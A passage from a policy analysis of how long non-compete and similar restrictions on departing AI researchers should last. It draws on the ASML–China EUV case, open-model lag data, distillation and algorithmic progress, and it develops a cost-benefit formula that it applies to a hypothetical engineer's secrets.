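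The team included Chinese-born engineers and scientists who had recently retired from ASML. Recruiters valued them because they had sensitive knowledge but faced fewer professional constraints than people who were still employed. In 2019, China had begun an aggressive drive to hire chip experts from abroad, offering signing bonuses that started at 3 million to 5 million yuan (about $420,000 to $700,000). One engineer received a bonus and an identity card in a false name, then recognised former colleagues inside who were also using aliases.

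Reuters described some of the recruits from ASML as recently retired but gave no departure dates, so it is unclear whether a restriction of one or two years would have covered them. ASML told Reuters that it could not control where former employees worked, though their confidentiality clauses still bound them. Enforcing such clauses abroad has proved difficult. In 2019 ASML won an $845 million judgment against a former engineer it accused of stealing trade secrets, but he filed for bankruptcy and carried on working in Beijing.

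Reuters' sources said the team could hardly have reverse-engineered the machines without the veterans' knowledge. By early 2025 the prototype was producing EUV light. Lin Nan, who had led ASML's work on light sources, joined a research institute in Shanghai, where his team filed eight patents on the subject in 18 months. According to zhangxinyue (2025) on the business site TMTPost, Lin's team reported converting 3.42 per cent of a laser's energy into EUV light, and commercial use requires 5.5 per cent.

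The former employees did not bring everything an EUV machine needs. The prototype lagged behind ASML's machines mainly because the team had trouble obtaining optical systems like those made by the German company Zeiss. The mirrors take months to polish, and knowing how they fit into the machine is not enough to make them. The project also used parts from older ASML machines and export-restricted components from Nikon and Canon. About 100 recent graduates took components apart and put them back together. It is impossible to say how much of the progress came from people rather than parts.

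The prototype had produced no working chips when Reuters reported on it, and still had not by August 2026, according to *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026). The Chinese government wanted working chips by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. In October a Shanghai company presented its own light source and promised to market it within three to five years. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) reported that the light source's performance fell far short of commercial requirements and that experts doubted China could develop a viable machine within a decade.

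One of the sceptics, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, also told The Korea Herald (*Why China's EUV ambitions are unlikely this decade*) that a single demonstration machine was possible but that mass production needs "decades of accumulated know-how". ASML took 18 years to get from a working prototype in 2001 to commercial chips in 2019. China might well be faster, since it knows the approach works and can study ASML's older machines.

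In June 2026 US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told ASML executives that one of the company's EUV machines might be operating in China, according to Gore-Langton (2026), in *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*. ASML denied it. If he was right, the machine may also have helped China progress, and the former engineers may deserve less of the credit.

The ASML case is still the best recent evidence for long restrictions. The recruits' knowledge remained useful to a project that ran for years, so a two-year restriction would probably have delayed their help but left most of its value. However, chipmakers still depend on a technology that ASML first got working in 2001, and few AI training methods have stayed in use nearly that long.

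### Classification periods are not measurements

Government classification periods are one possible source of a ready-made number. In the United States, Executive Order 13526, signed by President Barack Obama in December 2009, sets the defaults. An official who classifies information must choose a date or event for declassifying it, based on how long it is likely to stay sensitive. If the official cannot identify an earlier date or event, the period is ten years, or up to 25 if the information is sensitive enough.

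Under a 2009 US executive order, most classified records of permanent historical value lose their classification automatically after 25 years. Agencies can obtain exemptions that extend the period to 50 years, and to 75 or more for a few subjects, including human intelligence sources and key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction. Much nuclear weapon information instead falls under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which sets no date for automatic declassification. Presidents can replace executive orders, so anyone relying on these periods should first check that the order still applies.

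Officials choose these periods when the information is new, before anyone can know when a rival will learn it, so the numbers don't measure how long secrets lasted. Officials also have reason to err on the long side, because declassifying something too soon could end their careers, while almost nobody notices if they keep an outdated document secret. The Seitz task force found a tendency to classify too much for too long and called it understandable.

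Default classification periods have also changed for reasons unrelated to any measurement of how long secrets last. In 1970, much of the technical information classified Top Secret was scheduled to become public after 12 years. The Seitz task force thought this was much too long for most technical items. It recommended that officials set a limit of one to five years for each document and extend it only on clear evidence. The later default of ten years does not show that secrets had started to last longer.

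A document can also remain classified long after a rival has read it. The American bomb design was still secret in US law when the Soviet Union tested its copy in 1949, so classification is poor evidence that a rival still lacks the information. The 30 months for which Congress restricts former intelligence staff is likewise poor evidence of how long secrets last, because lawmakers chose that period as a policy.

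### Secrets that never leaked and leaks that nobody noticed

Historians and journalists mostly write about secrets that got out. Suppose four of a company's ten secrets leak, after one, two, three and four years, and the other six are still safe after ten years. Someone who studies only the leaks will report an average life of two and a half years, even though more than half of the secrets have lasted at least ten. Ablon and Bogart could avoid this mistake because their list included flaws still unknown to the public, whereas collections of famous espionage cases leave out the secrets that are still safe.

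The list was incomplete because BUSBY withheld an estimated 20 to 30 recent exploits to protect current operations. Those exploits were presumably still useful, so leaving them out probably made lifetimes look somewhat shorter. BUSBY may also be unlike other groups in the trade. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* called the dataset small and potentially idiosyncratic.

Undetected leaks, by contrast, make secrets seem to last longer than they did. Fuchs confessed in January 1950, four and a half years after he described the bomb. An American official who reviewed the secret in 1948 would have thought it was safe. Theodore Hall, another Los Alamos physicist who passed information to the Soviet Union, was not publicly exposed until the 1990s. The Shenzhen laboratory finished its prototype months before Reuters revealed it, and had presumably been using the engineers' knowledge for much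 longer.

The RAND study has this problem too. Lawfare pointed out that the study measured when flaws became public, but the greater worry is how often a hostile intelligence service finds the same flaw and keeps it secret. Public disclosures could overstate that risk, because many more people look for flaws than work for any one such service, or understate it, because a service that finds a flaw has good reason not to publish it.

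There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out. An employer could gather better evidence by writing down its secrets while they are new and checking each year which have appeared in published work or a competitor's product. It would still miss rivals who use a method without disclosing it. If Holt's employer argues that the architecture test in item 6 must still be secret because nobody has mentioned it in thirteen months, a reviewer should give that argument some weight but not treat it as proof.

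## How quickly AI knowledge spreads and goes out of date

Most of the evidence on how quickly AI knowledge spreads comes from comparing closed models with open ones, whose weights anyone can download. In most comparisons made in 2026, the best open models were three to eight months behind the best closed ones. This lag doesn't show how long a restriction should last, because it measures how long rivals take to match a model's performance, which they can do without learning the methods behind it.

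### Matching a model and learning its method

The half-life of a secret method depends on how soon a rival learns it, somebody publishes it or a better one replaces it.

A rival can match a method's performance without knowing the method. If it needs twice as much computing power to do so, it would still want the original method, which could halve its computing costs.

Each of the common measurements captures only part of this.

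| Measurement | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Lag of open models | A rival matches the performance | Whether the rival used the same method |
| Time a model stays in the lead | Another model exceeds the performance | Whether the new leader still relies on the old method |
| Time to replicate a named method | A rival learns the method or finds an equivalent | Rivals that replicate it and say nothing |
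| Date of a paper or code release | Publication | Details that the developer left out |
| Yearly gain in efficiency | Better methods replace older ones | How long any one method lasts |
| Age of cited papers | Researchers move on to newer work | Knowledge too basic to cite |

An employer would most like to know when a rival privately learns a method, and none of these measurements dates that reliably.

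### How far open models lag

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open models had been on average four months behind the leading models since January. It used the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmark tests into one number. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch took the best open model then available and measured the time since the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better.

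"Not significantly better" is a test that is generous to open models. ECI scores are uncertain, so Epoch recalculated them many times from random samples of the benchmark results. It counted an open model as level with a closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. When Epoch required a strictly higher score instead, the lag grew to six months. Even the lag under the generous test was longer than the three-month average Epoch had earlier found for January 2023 to October 2025.

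Epoch thinks its method may understate the gap between open and closed models. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them more for the public ones. Leading closed developers also don't always release their most capable models, and a departing employee may know about the unreleased ones.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, estimated that leading open models were four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber abilities, the only area it examined. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also tested models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimated would take a human expert about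 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model almost seven months older. AISI treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence because it has only a few of them.

AISI had measured lags of six to ten months for open models from January to September 2025, so the cyber gap had narrowed. It is unclear whether it kept narrowing. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared a newer Z.ai model, GLM-5.3, with earlier closed models on Epoch's cyber index. AISI and Epoch use different tests, so the longer lag in October is not evidence of a trend. AISI also made no special effort to get the most out of the open models, which may have made them look slightly further behind than they were.

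Estimates of how far a single model lags can differ fourfold depending on the tests used. In DeepSeek's own results, its open model V4 Pro was about level with US models from two months earlier. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) ran nine benchmarks, some of them not public, and put V4 Pro about eight months behind. DeepSeek acknowledged a lag of three to six months in its technical paper, as the think tank CFR noted. CAISI's estimate is probably the most reliable of the three, because it committed to its benchmarks in advance and developers can't easily tune a model for questions they have never seen. However, a US agency may have some interest in finding a US lead.

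Later figures fall in the same range. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (Tom's Hardware) reports that Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, calculated a lag of about 4.4 months from data up to 1 September 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, on which the lag was about seven months. On 3 December, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the leading closed models and Amazon's Ergo, another open model, 177 days behind.

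Comparisons across several years are less reliable. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) warns against using one set of benchmarks for every period. New models all do well on old benchmarks and old models all do badly on new ones, so the scores don't show which models are better.

All these lags are measured from a model's public release, but employees know its methods well before then. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. Holt last saw the data proportions in item 4 of her inventory in September 2026, five months before her employer plans to release the model that uses them. If outsiders begin to catch up only when the model is released, those five months must be added to the lag.

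However, part of each lag is the time needed to train a model. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) assumes that a rival who understood a new method on the day of its release would still need about three months for a training run. So if an open model catches up after four months, its developer may have understood the important methods within weeks. A former employee who explained them on release day would then have saved the developer only those weeks.

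### Time in the lead

An engineer who leaves a closed developer may well join another, and those companies are much closer to each other in capability. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the ECI for about a year from March 2023. The second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months, according to Epoch AI. The Decoder reported that the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024 and that the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

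Seven weeks would be a poor estimate of how long a secret lasts, because many changes of leader are smaller than the index can reliably measure. In Epoch's table from May 2026, GPT-5.2 scores 0.27 points above Gemini 3 Pro, which came out 23 days earlier, but the uncertainty range for each model is about ten points wide. The new leading model can also come from the same company as the old one, and it may rely on all the same secrets.

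The frequent changes suggest that no closed developer has methods far better than everyone else's. But two companies may reach similar scores with different methods, and each could then gain a lot by adding the other's ideas to its own.

### From private use to public replication

OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's architecture, size or training method. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* found that no open model matched GPT-4 for more than a year, until Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Meta released that model in July 2024, 16 months after GPT-4 came out and 23 months after OpenAI finished training it. Meta described its methods at length, but outsiders could not tell which of them OpenAI had used.

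In late 2020 DeepMind presented AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, at a scientific contest. According to Epoch AI, a small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months, with limited public information. DeepMind published its full method and code at about the same time, in July 2021, which was too late to explain how the team had got so close.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, spread faster still. OpenAI released the first of them, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024. It disclosed that it had used reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, but hid the model's full reasoning from users. DeepSeek previewed its own reasoning model in November. It released the finished model, R1, on 20 January 2025, 130 days after o1-preview, with downloadable weights and a paper on how it was trained.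 On the tests in *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, R1 was the first really capable open reasoning model but had not fully caught up.

The approach behind OpenAI's o1 was probably secret for much longer than 130 days. In November 2023 Reuters reported on an OpenAI project called Q*, which later reports linked to the work behind o1. If those reports were right, the approach stayed inside OpenAI for about ten months before o1's release, and a rival published an equivalent about 14 months after the Reuters report.

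DeepSeek could not confirm what OpenAI had done, and the two methods may have differed. Any difference hardly matters for judging a restriction, because a rival with an equivalent method has little use for the original. DeepSeek's paper also described two approaches that had failed, so other developers could learn from those failures without paying for the experiments.

Simply knowing that reasoning models worked probably helped competitors more than most leaks would have.

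### Copying a model's outputs

A rival can also catch up without hiring anyone. It asks a stronger model a large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers, a practice usually called distillation. Anthropic has accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with its Claude models.

Distillation uses a modest amount of text by the standards of AI training. Developers can distil R1 with about four billion tokens (words or fragments of words), according to Epoch AI, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude. Epoch guesses that distillation lets a developer reach similar abilities with several times less computing power, though probably not ten times less. It calls the evidence patchy, and the savings vary greatly between benchmarks.

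Outsiders can seldom prove that a developer has distilled another developer's model. Researchers at Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Axios reported the suggestion in *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) but did not confirm it, and GLM-5.2's developer, Z.ai, did not respond to a request for comment.

Distillation works less well as the receiving model gets smaller. On a mathematics competition test, R1 scored 79.8 per cent, while models distilled from it scored 72.6 per cent with 32 billion weights and 28.9 per cent with 1.5 billion. Distilled models may also do well on popular benchmarks but worse on other tasks. When UK AISI and CAISI (2026) tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on cyber tasks, it performed significantly below the newest leading models, and The Decoder suggested distillation as a possible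 explanation. A developer that wants strong reasoning usually still has to build its own system for large-scale reinforcement learning.

Because of distillation, the open-model lag is a poor guide to how long methods stay secret. A rival that trains on a model's answers gets closer to its performance but learns little about how the developer trained it or what the training cost. Holt's change to the training rule, item 3 on her list, could not be recognised from a chatbot's replies, so a rival that had matched the model's performance by copying its answers would still want it.

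Distillation also makes restrictions less effective. An employer could stop every former engineer from talking and still lose much of its lead to a competitor with many customer accounts. The employer could reserve its best models for selected customers, which might protect the lead better than adding six months to a non-compete.

### How fast better methods arrive

Researchers measure how quickly AI methods are replaced by estimating how much less computing power a developer needs each year to get the same result. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the requirement halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, almost a threefold gain each year. In December 2025, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) suggested a far higher figure in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually Be 60× per Year*.

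The two estimates measure different things. Ho and colleagues looked at how well models predict text. Scher looked at how few resources a later developer needs to reach a general level of ability that someone else has already reached. Scher's estimate therefore includes gains from better data, post-training and distillation as well as new training methods, along with the advantage of knowing that the goal is possible.

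Some people doubt that a yearly rate makes sense. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* disputes that gains have been steadily exponential. It attributes some of the progress to tuning for particular hardware and model sizes, which can yield only limited gains, and some to better data and distillation. Other changes, such as training a model on human feedback, add abilities that an efficiency figure cannot measure.

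A reply, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, compares Gopher, which DeepMind announced in 2021, with two open model families from 2023, Pythia and Cerebras-GPT. Gopher reached the same score on a test of common sense with roughly a tenth of the computing power, and nothing in DeepMind's paper obviously explained why. Better data may account for much of the difference, and the open teams were not trying to build the strongest possible model. Still, the gap suggests that a company can hold, for more than a year, an advantage that outsiders can't trace to any single method.

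*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites work by Gundlach and colleagues showing that several of the most important methods bring different benefits in small and large training runs. A method might save a university almost nothing and a leading company a great deal, so no single rate describes both.

Holt's item 3 cuts the computing needed for training by a tenth. At the rate that Ho and colleagues found, the whole field achieves a saving of that size in about five weeks. If progress is sixtyfold a year, it takes about nine days. But her secret doesn't expire that quickly, because a rival that has made other improvements can often add hers on top. The comparison is more useful for judging how much the secret is worth. If rivals find savings of that size every few weeks, it would be hard to justify keeping Holt out of work for two years to protect one of them.

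### Ageing know-how

Citations give a rough idea of how quickly AI researchers move on from older work. *Forgotten Knowledge* (Singh, Rungta and colleagues, 2023) found that about 62 per cent of the papers cited in language-processing research had appeared in the previous five years, and only about 17 per cent were more than ten years old. The field has grown quickly, so there are more recent papers to cite, and researchers rarely cite what everyone already knows. Even so, a typical cited paper has stayed useful for years, far longer than the weeks a typical model spends in the lead.

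Technical skills also seem to lose value over years. In *Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers*, Deming and Noray (2020) found that American graduates in subjects such as computer science and engineering start with a large pay advantage over other graduates, but it shrinks by more than half in the first decade of work. They attribute this to employers continually asking for new skills, so that experienced workers lose part of their advantage over recent graduates. Pay is an indirect measure of how useful someone's knowledge is, because it also reflects promotions and career changes.

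Statisticians also estimate how quickly research loses value to the company that paid for it. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis has used rates of about 40 per cent a year for computer manufacturers, 22 per cent for software publishers and 10 per cent for drug companies. At those rates, research loses half its value in about 16 months for computer manufacturers, just under three years for software publishers and six and a half years for drug companies.

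These depreciation rates are a closer measure of what a restriction protects than citations are, because a company's profit from research falls both when competitors copy it and when something better appears. But they are averages for whole industries, based partly on economic models. AI developers release new models far more often than computer makers replaced their products when economists made these estimates, so 16 months may be too long for a typical AI method. None of this evidence separates secret research from research that companies published or patented.

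### Knowledge that lasts

Some AI knowledge has stayed useful for much longer. Google researchers published the transformer, the architecture behind most language models, in 2017, and developers still built on it in 2026. But the transformer has been public from the start, so its lasting value is not a reason for long restrictions. An employer that cites it would also need to show that its own secrets will stay both useful and unknown.

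Skill at running very large training jobs is harder to learn from papers. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and only a few companies have enough chips to find out which. Scher estimates that the people who matter to frontier AI development number in the thousands or tens of thousands. Rival companies pay heavily for them. Junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, against $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, according to Epoch AI. Part of that pay is for research judgement, the ability to choose which experiment to run next. Judgement probably stays useful longer than any method, but it counts as general skill.

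Knowledge of what doesn't work can outlast the model it came from. MiniMax and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) use much more computing power for experiments than for their final training runs. Evidently they can't simply get the results of those experiments from published work. An engineer who knew which large experiments were pointless could help them for as long as they were considering the same ideas.

This is a stronger reason to restrict Holt over item 6, the failed architecture test, than over item 4, the data proportions. The data proportions will probably change within the next model or two. A rival may not test the architecture at large scale for years, because the test would take four months and might fail. But if most rivals have lost interest in the architecture, they won't run the test, and her knowledge won't help them. The employer would have to show that someone is still seriously considering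 the architecture.

### If AI systems do more of the research

AI systems already do some of the work of AI research. One small sign, reported in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, is that contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, merged very-high-effort code on about 8 per cent of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from about 2 per cent a year earlier.

Automating AI research could shorten how long a method gives its developer an advantage, because rivals could try more ideas and sooner find the same method or a better one. If every developer worked three times as fast, an advantage that would now last a year would last four months. A restriction based on evidence from before the speedup would then be three times too long.

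Automated research could also make a short lead more valuable. In the same example, companies would do as much research in three months as they now do in nine. The leader could use its better models to do still more research, which might widen its lead. In April 2026, Epoch thought the gains from automated research were perhaps noticeable but not game-changing. It expected that to change within a few years, and thought companies with the most computing power might then pull further ahead.

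Restrictions should be shorter when methods go out of date sooner, even if a lead in AI also becomes more valuable, because a more valuable lead doesn't keep an obsolete method useful.

The example assumes that everyone speeds up together, which may be wrong. A rival with weaker models and fewer chips might speed up much less, so a secret could last almost as long against that rival as it does now. Researchers also disagree about how much a shortage of computing power would slow automated research. If it did, there would be more ideas than computing power to test them, and knowing which experiments to skip would be more valuable than it is today.

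### If governments agreed to stop

AI knowledge goes out of date because people keep doing research. Barnett and Scher want governments to be able to halt frontier AI development worldwide until it can continue safely, which they think might take decades. During such a halt, the best methods would largely stop going out of date.

Scher guesses that effort on frontier research would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. If better methods arrived in proportion to the effort, a method that would otherwise stay current for a year could stay current for 10 to 100 years. The true relation is probably less simple, but it seems clear that less effort would keep methods current for longer. Publication would also slow under Scher's proposal to have inspectors review permitted research before it appears.

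Research would not stop completely. Scher cites work by Barnett finding that about half of the innovations behind two well-known models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, needed less computing power than eight advanced chips provide. Scher knows of no way to reliably find every group of chips that small. A secret project could keep discovering methods, especially if AI systems did the work. Testing those methods at large scale would take more chips and be easier to detect.

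A former engineer would then be most valuable to a secret project of this kind. Ordinary competitors could not lawfully use what she knew to build a better model, so barring her from joining them would achieve little. Her skill at running large training jobs would fade without practice, as MacKenzie and Spinardi argued about weapon designers, but a method she could write on a single page would remain useful. A twelve-month restriction set before the halt began would end with that method almost as useful as on her last-access date.

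## Calculating how long a restriction should last

A restriction lets a secret go out of date before the person who knows it is free to pass it on. Each month of restriction also imposes a burden, mostly on that person. The restriction should end when another month would do more harm than good, and a short formula can calculate when that is.

Hodges and Taylor (2005), in *The Business Fallout from the Rapid Obsolescence and Planned Obsolescence*, proposed something similar for US courts. They wanted judges, advised by court-appointed experts on obsolescence, to limit each non-compete to the useful life of the employee's knowledge. Under their rule, the longer a secret stays useful, the longer the restriction it justifies. The answer changes for the most durable secrets if the drawbacks of the restriction are also counted, and these secrets may justify no time limit.

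Economists have paid surprisingly little attention to the length of non-competes. Wickelgren (2015) observed that almost all earlier models treated a non-compete as something a worker either has or doesn't have.

### A model with four inputs

The calculation needs four quantities:

- q is the probability that the person passes the knowledge to a rival once free to do so.
- V is the loss if they pass it on at once, in money or any other unit.
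- T is the half-life of the secret in months.
- c is the monthly cost of the restriction to everyone affected, in the same unit as V.

Suppose the restriction lasts t months and the person leaks the secret, if at all, on the day it ends. The chance that the secret still gives a rival anything has by then halved t/T times, so the expected loss from a leak is qV·2^(−t/T). The restriction itself has cost ct. The best length is the one that makes this total as small as possible:

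**qV·2^(−t/T) + ct**

Extending the restriction adds to the cost at a rate of c per month. It reduces the expected loss at a rate of (ln 2/T)·qV·2^(−t/T) per month, where ln 2 is about 0.693. This saving is largest at the start and shrinks as the secret ages. The restriction should end when the saving has fallen to c, which happens when 2^(t/T) equals ln 2·qV/(cT). Taking logarithms to base 2 and multiplying by T gives the best length, t*:

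**t* = T·log₂(ln 2·qV/(cT))**

If the result is negative, even the first month costs more than it saves, and the best length is zero.

Only the ratio qV/c matters, and it is measured in months. Suppose an engineer's secret would cost her old employer $40 million (V) if she took it straight to a rival, and there is a 5 per cent chance (q) that she would. The expected loss is $2 million. If restricting her costs $40,000 a month (c), qV/c is 50 months, so the expected loss equals the cost of restricting her for 50 months.

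The monthly cost of a restriction includes the engineer's lost pay and fading skills, and the work that a new employer and the public go without. If she is on garden leave, her salary shifts part of that cost from her to the company, so it should not be added as a separate cost.

This model is an illustration, and all its inputs are assumed. Evidence from other fields and from AI gives only rough half-lives, and nobody has good figures for q or V. *AI Integrity* (2026) describes the field of securing algorithmic secrets as significantly underdeveloped. Simple models with estimated inputs can still help people reason about timing. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) uses one to ask when a state should exploit a secret weakness in an enemy's computers, and presents it as an aid to human judgement.

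### What the formula gives

Throughout the table, qV/c is 50 months. Total cost is the cost of the restriction plus the remaining expected loss, measured in months of restriction. With no restriction, the total is always 50.

| Half-life (months) | Best length (months) | Total cost at that length |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 11 |
| 4 | 12.5 | 18 |
| 8 | 17 | 28 |
| 12 | 18 | 36 |
| 36 | 0 | 50 |

The best restriction length at first rises with the secret's half-life, because a more durable secret takes longer to become harmless. It peaks at a little over 18 months when the half-life is about 13 months, then falls to zero when the half-life reaches about 35 months.

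For knowledge with a 36-month half-life, the calculated restriction is zero months. The first month would reduce the expected loss by only about 0.95 times that month's cost, and each later month would reduce it by less. A temporary restriction is a poor tool for knowledge that ages this slowly. A confidentiality duty, or a technical fix where one exists, suits it better.

Much higher stakes can also justify a long restriction on durable knowledge. If qV/c is 500 months and the half-life is 36 months, the best length is about 118 months, or nearly ten years. Even then, about a tenth of the original expected loss remains when the restriction ends.

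If some restriction was already worthwhile, doubling the stakes adds exactly one half-life to the best length, because the extra half-life cuts the doubled loss back to its original size. With a half-life of four months, raising qV/c from 50 to 100 lengthens the restriction from 12.5 months to 16.5. With the same half-life, an employer that claims its secret is worth ten times a reviewer's estimate is therefore asking for only about 13 extra months.

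The formula can also test a length that somebody has already set. Whatever the half-life, the longest restriction it can justify is qV/c divided by 2.718, or about 37 per cent of qV/c. Anyone who defends a five-year restriction is therefore claiming that the expected loss is worth at least 163 months of the restriction's cost. That claim is much harder to defend for a ban on all AI work than for a narrow ban that costs most people almost nothing, such as a ban on working for one foreign government.

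### Two of Holt's secrets

Two of the four items on Karin Holt's list that need a time limit are enough to show how to combine different half-lives. In this example, the data proportions (item 4) have a half-life of 4 months, the failed architecture test (item 6) has a half-life of 36 months, and qV/c is 50 months for each.

Holt last saw the data proportions on 30 September 2026, so the count starts on that date. She last saw the architecture test ten months earlier. The 50 months for that item are its remaining useful life as of September, after the reviewer has checked that nobody has published a similar test.

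The best single limit is about 19 months, which would end in late April 2028. Alone, the data proportions would justify 12.5 months, and the architecture test would justify no restriction. The combined limit is longer because one restriction protects both secrets for the same monthly cost. After 15 months, for example, another month would save about 0.6 times its cost by protecting the data proportions and 0.7 times its cost by protecting the architecture test, for a total of about 1.3 times its cost.

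A broad limit that narrows after a year does better. Suppose Holt may not join any competitor for the first 12 months. From then until month 36, she may take any job but may not help choose or test architectures of the kind that failed. Suppose also that the narrow limit costs a fifth as much per month as the broad one.

| Limit on Holt | Cost of limit | Expected loss, data proportions | Expected loss, architecture test | Total |
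|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Broad, 12 months | 12 | 6 | 40 | 58 |
| Broad, 19 months | 19 | 2 | 35 | 56 |
| Broad, 36 months | 36 | 0 | 25 | 61 |
| Broad for 12 months, narrow until month 36 | 17 | 6 | 25 | 48 |

Extending the limit from 12 months to 19 improves the total by only about two. Because the inputs are so uncertain, a reviewer could reasonably choose the shorter limit and give Holt the benefit of the doubt.

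The advantage of narrowing depends on how much freedom Holt regains. If the narrow limit were half as burdensome as the broad one, the total would be about 55, hardly better than 19 months of the broad limit. A narrow limit is also harder to police, but even if it stopped only half the leaks it was meant to, it would prevent about seven months' worth of expected loss while imposing about five months' worth of burden.

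Holt spends the first three months of any limit on her accounting project, still employed and paid, so she loses little during that time. This slightly reduces her total loss under every limit in the table but doesn't change the best end date.

### Where the assumptions may be wrong

**The secret may not age at a constant rate.** A constant rate fitted the software flaws that Ablon and Bogart studied, but an AI secret may barely age until a model is released. If Holt's data proportions only start to age when the model that uses them comes out in February 2027, the best limit for them is 17.5 months instead of 12.5. If a secret is certain to become public on a known date, no restriction should continue past that date.

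Half-lives can also change over time. Just Security's *The Declining Half-Life of Secrets* argued that many intelligence secrets that might once have lasted 25 years or more now come out much sooner. A shorter half-life can make the best restriction shorter or longer. The best length falls from 17 months to 12.5 if the half-life falls from eight months to four, but it rises from zero to 17 months if the half-life falls from 36 months to 18, because the knowledge then ages fast enough to make a restriction worthwhile.

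When the half-life is uncertain, using its average in the formula can make the restriction too long. Suppose a secret is equally likely to have a half-life of 4 months or 36 months. The average is 20 months, for which the formula gives a best length of 16 months. Weighing the two possibilities separately gives only about 11 months, because by then the secret has either lost most of its value or is losing it so slowly that waiting longer would make little difference.

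**The person may leak before or during the restriction.** The restriction doesn't prevent such a leak, so q should count only leaks the restriction could prevent. If half of all leaks would happen anyway, q halves and the best length is one half-life shorter.

Some people steal information before they leave. *Justification of a Pattern for Detecting Intellectual Property Theft by Departing Insiders* (Moore, McIntire and colleagues, 2013) examined 48 US cases and found that over half the insiders stole something within 30 days of leaving. From 26 cases with exact dates, it estimated that reviewing a leaver's last 60 days of activity would catch about 70 per cent of final thefts, but the curve behind that estimate fitted the data poorly. The 26 cases also included only people who stole before leaving, so they can't show how many others leaked from memory afterwards.

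Gekker and colleagues mention a former Google engineer who was convicted of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets to benefit China. Checking logs before someone leaves probably does more against this kind of file copying than extra months of restriction.

**A leak may come some time after the restriction ends.** A new recruit might need six months to reach a position where her knowledge affects anything. The secret becomes more dated during those months even though she is no longer restricted, so the best restriction would be six months shorter than if her knowledge mattered immediately.

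Someone who intends to sell a secret may have a better reason to wait. Axelrod and Iliev imagined an attacker whose stakes each year are set by the roll of a die, and whose secret weapon may stop working once used. If the weapon has only a one in ten chance of surviving the year unused, the attacker should use it at once, however low the stakes. If it is sure to survive, the attacker should wait for a roll of at least four. Likewise, the holder of a durable secret may wait until a rival needs it badly. This raises V and so lengthens the calculated restriction, but a patient seller can outlast most restrictions, which is another reason to rely on other protections for durable secrets.

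If a few months' lead would settle which company or country dominates AI, the secret's value, V, could be many times larger. An eightfold increase in V lengthens the best restriction by three half-lives, so for a secret with a four-month half-life it rises from 12.5 months to 24.5. But if the race will be over in nine months, the secret loses that extra value then, so the high stakes may justify a very strict restriction for nine months but not for two years.

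A race may also make methods go out of date sooner. If the stakes double and the half-life falls from four months to two, the best restriction length falls from 12.5 months to about 10. The stakes would have to more than quadruple to keep the best length at 12.5 months.

Each extra month away may harm a researcher's career more than the last. Suppose the monthly harm, c, doubles after the first year. The best restriction length for a secret with a 12-month half-life then falls from 18 months to 12.

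**For most people, q is unknown and probably tiny.** *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947* (Herbig, 2017) studied 209 Americans who committed espionage-related offences between 1947 and 2015. Of these, 62 held no security clearance when they began. Twenty-one of the 62 worked with somebody who still had access, while only ten relied on their own memory of classified information, one relied on an accomplice's memory, and two had kept classified material to sell after losing access.

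Thirteen people in nearly seventy years is very few, given that millions of Americans held clearances in that time. But Herbig could count only known cases, and fear of prison presumably stopped some people from revealing secrets. Even with a low q, the danger is real, since Ronald Pelton, one of the ten who relied on memory, received a life sentence.

An employment limit and a travel limit should use different values of q. Holt could help a new employer avoid the failed architecture without meaning to betray anyone, so q for that item may be quite high when she joins a competitor. The chance that she would sell the same result to a foreign intelligence service is probably tiny.

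Suppose V/c is 500 months and the half-life is four months. The best length is 12.5 months if q is 10 per cent and zero if q is 1 per cent. Now suppose that one person in a hundred is certain to leak and the other 99 never would. The best length for that person is about 26 months, but if nobody can tell who it is, the best length for all hundred is still zero. Better evidence about individuals would help, though nationality and family ties are weak evidence that someone will betray a secret.

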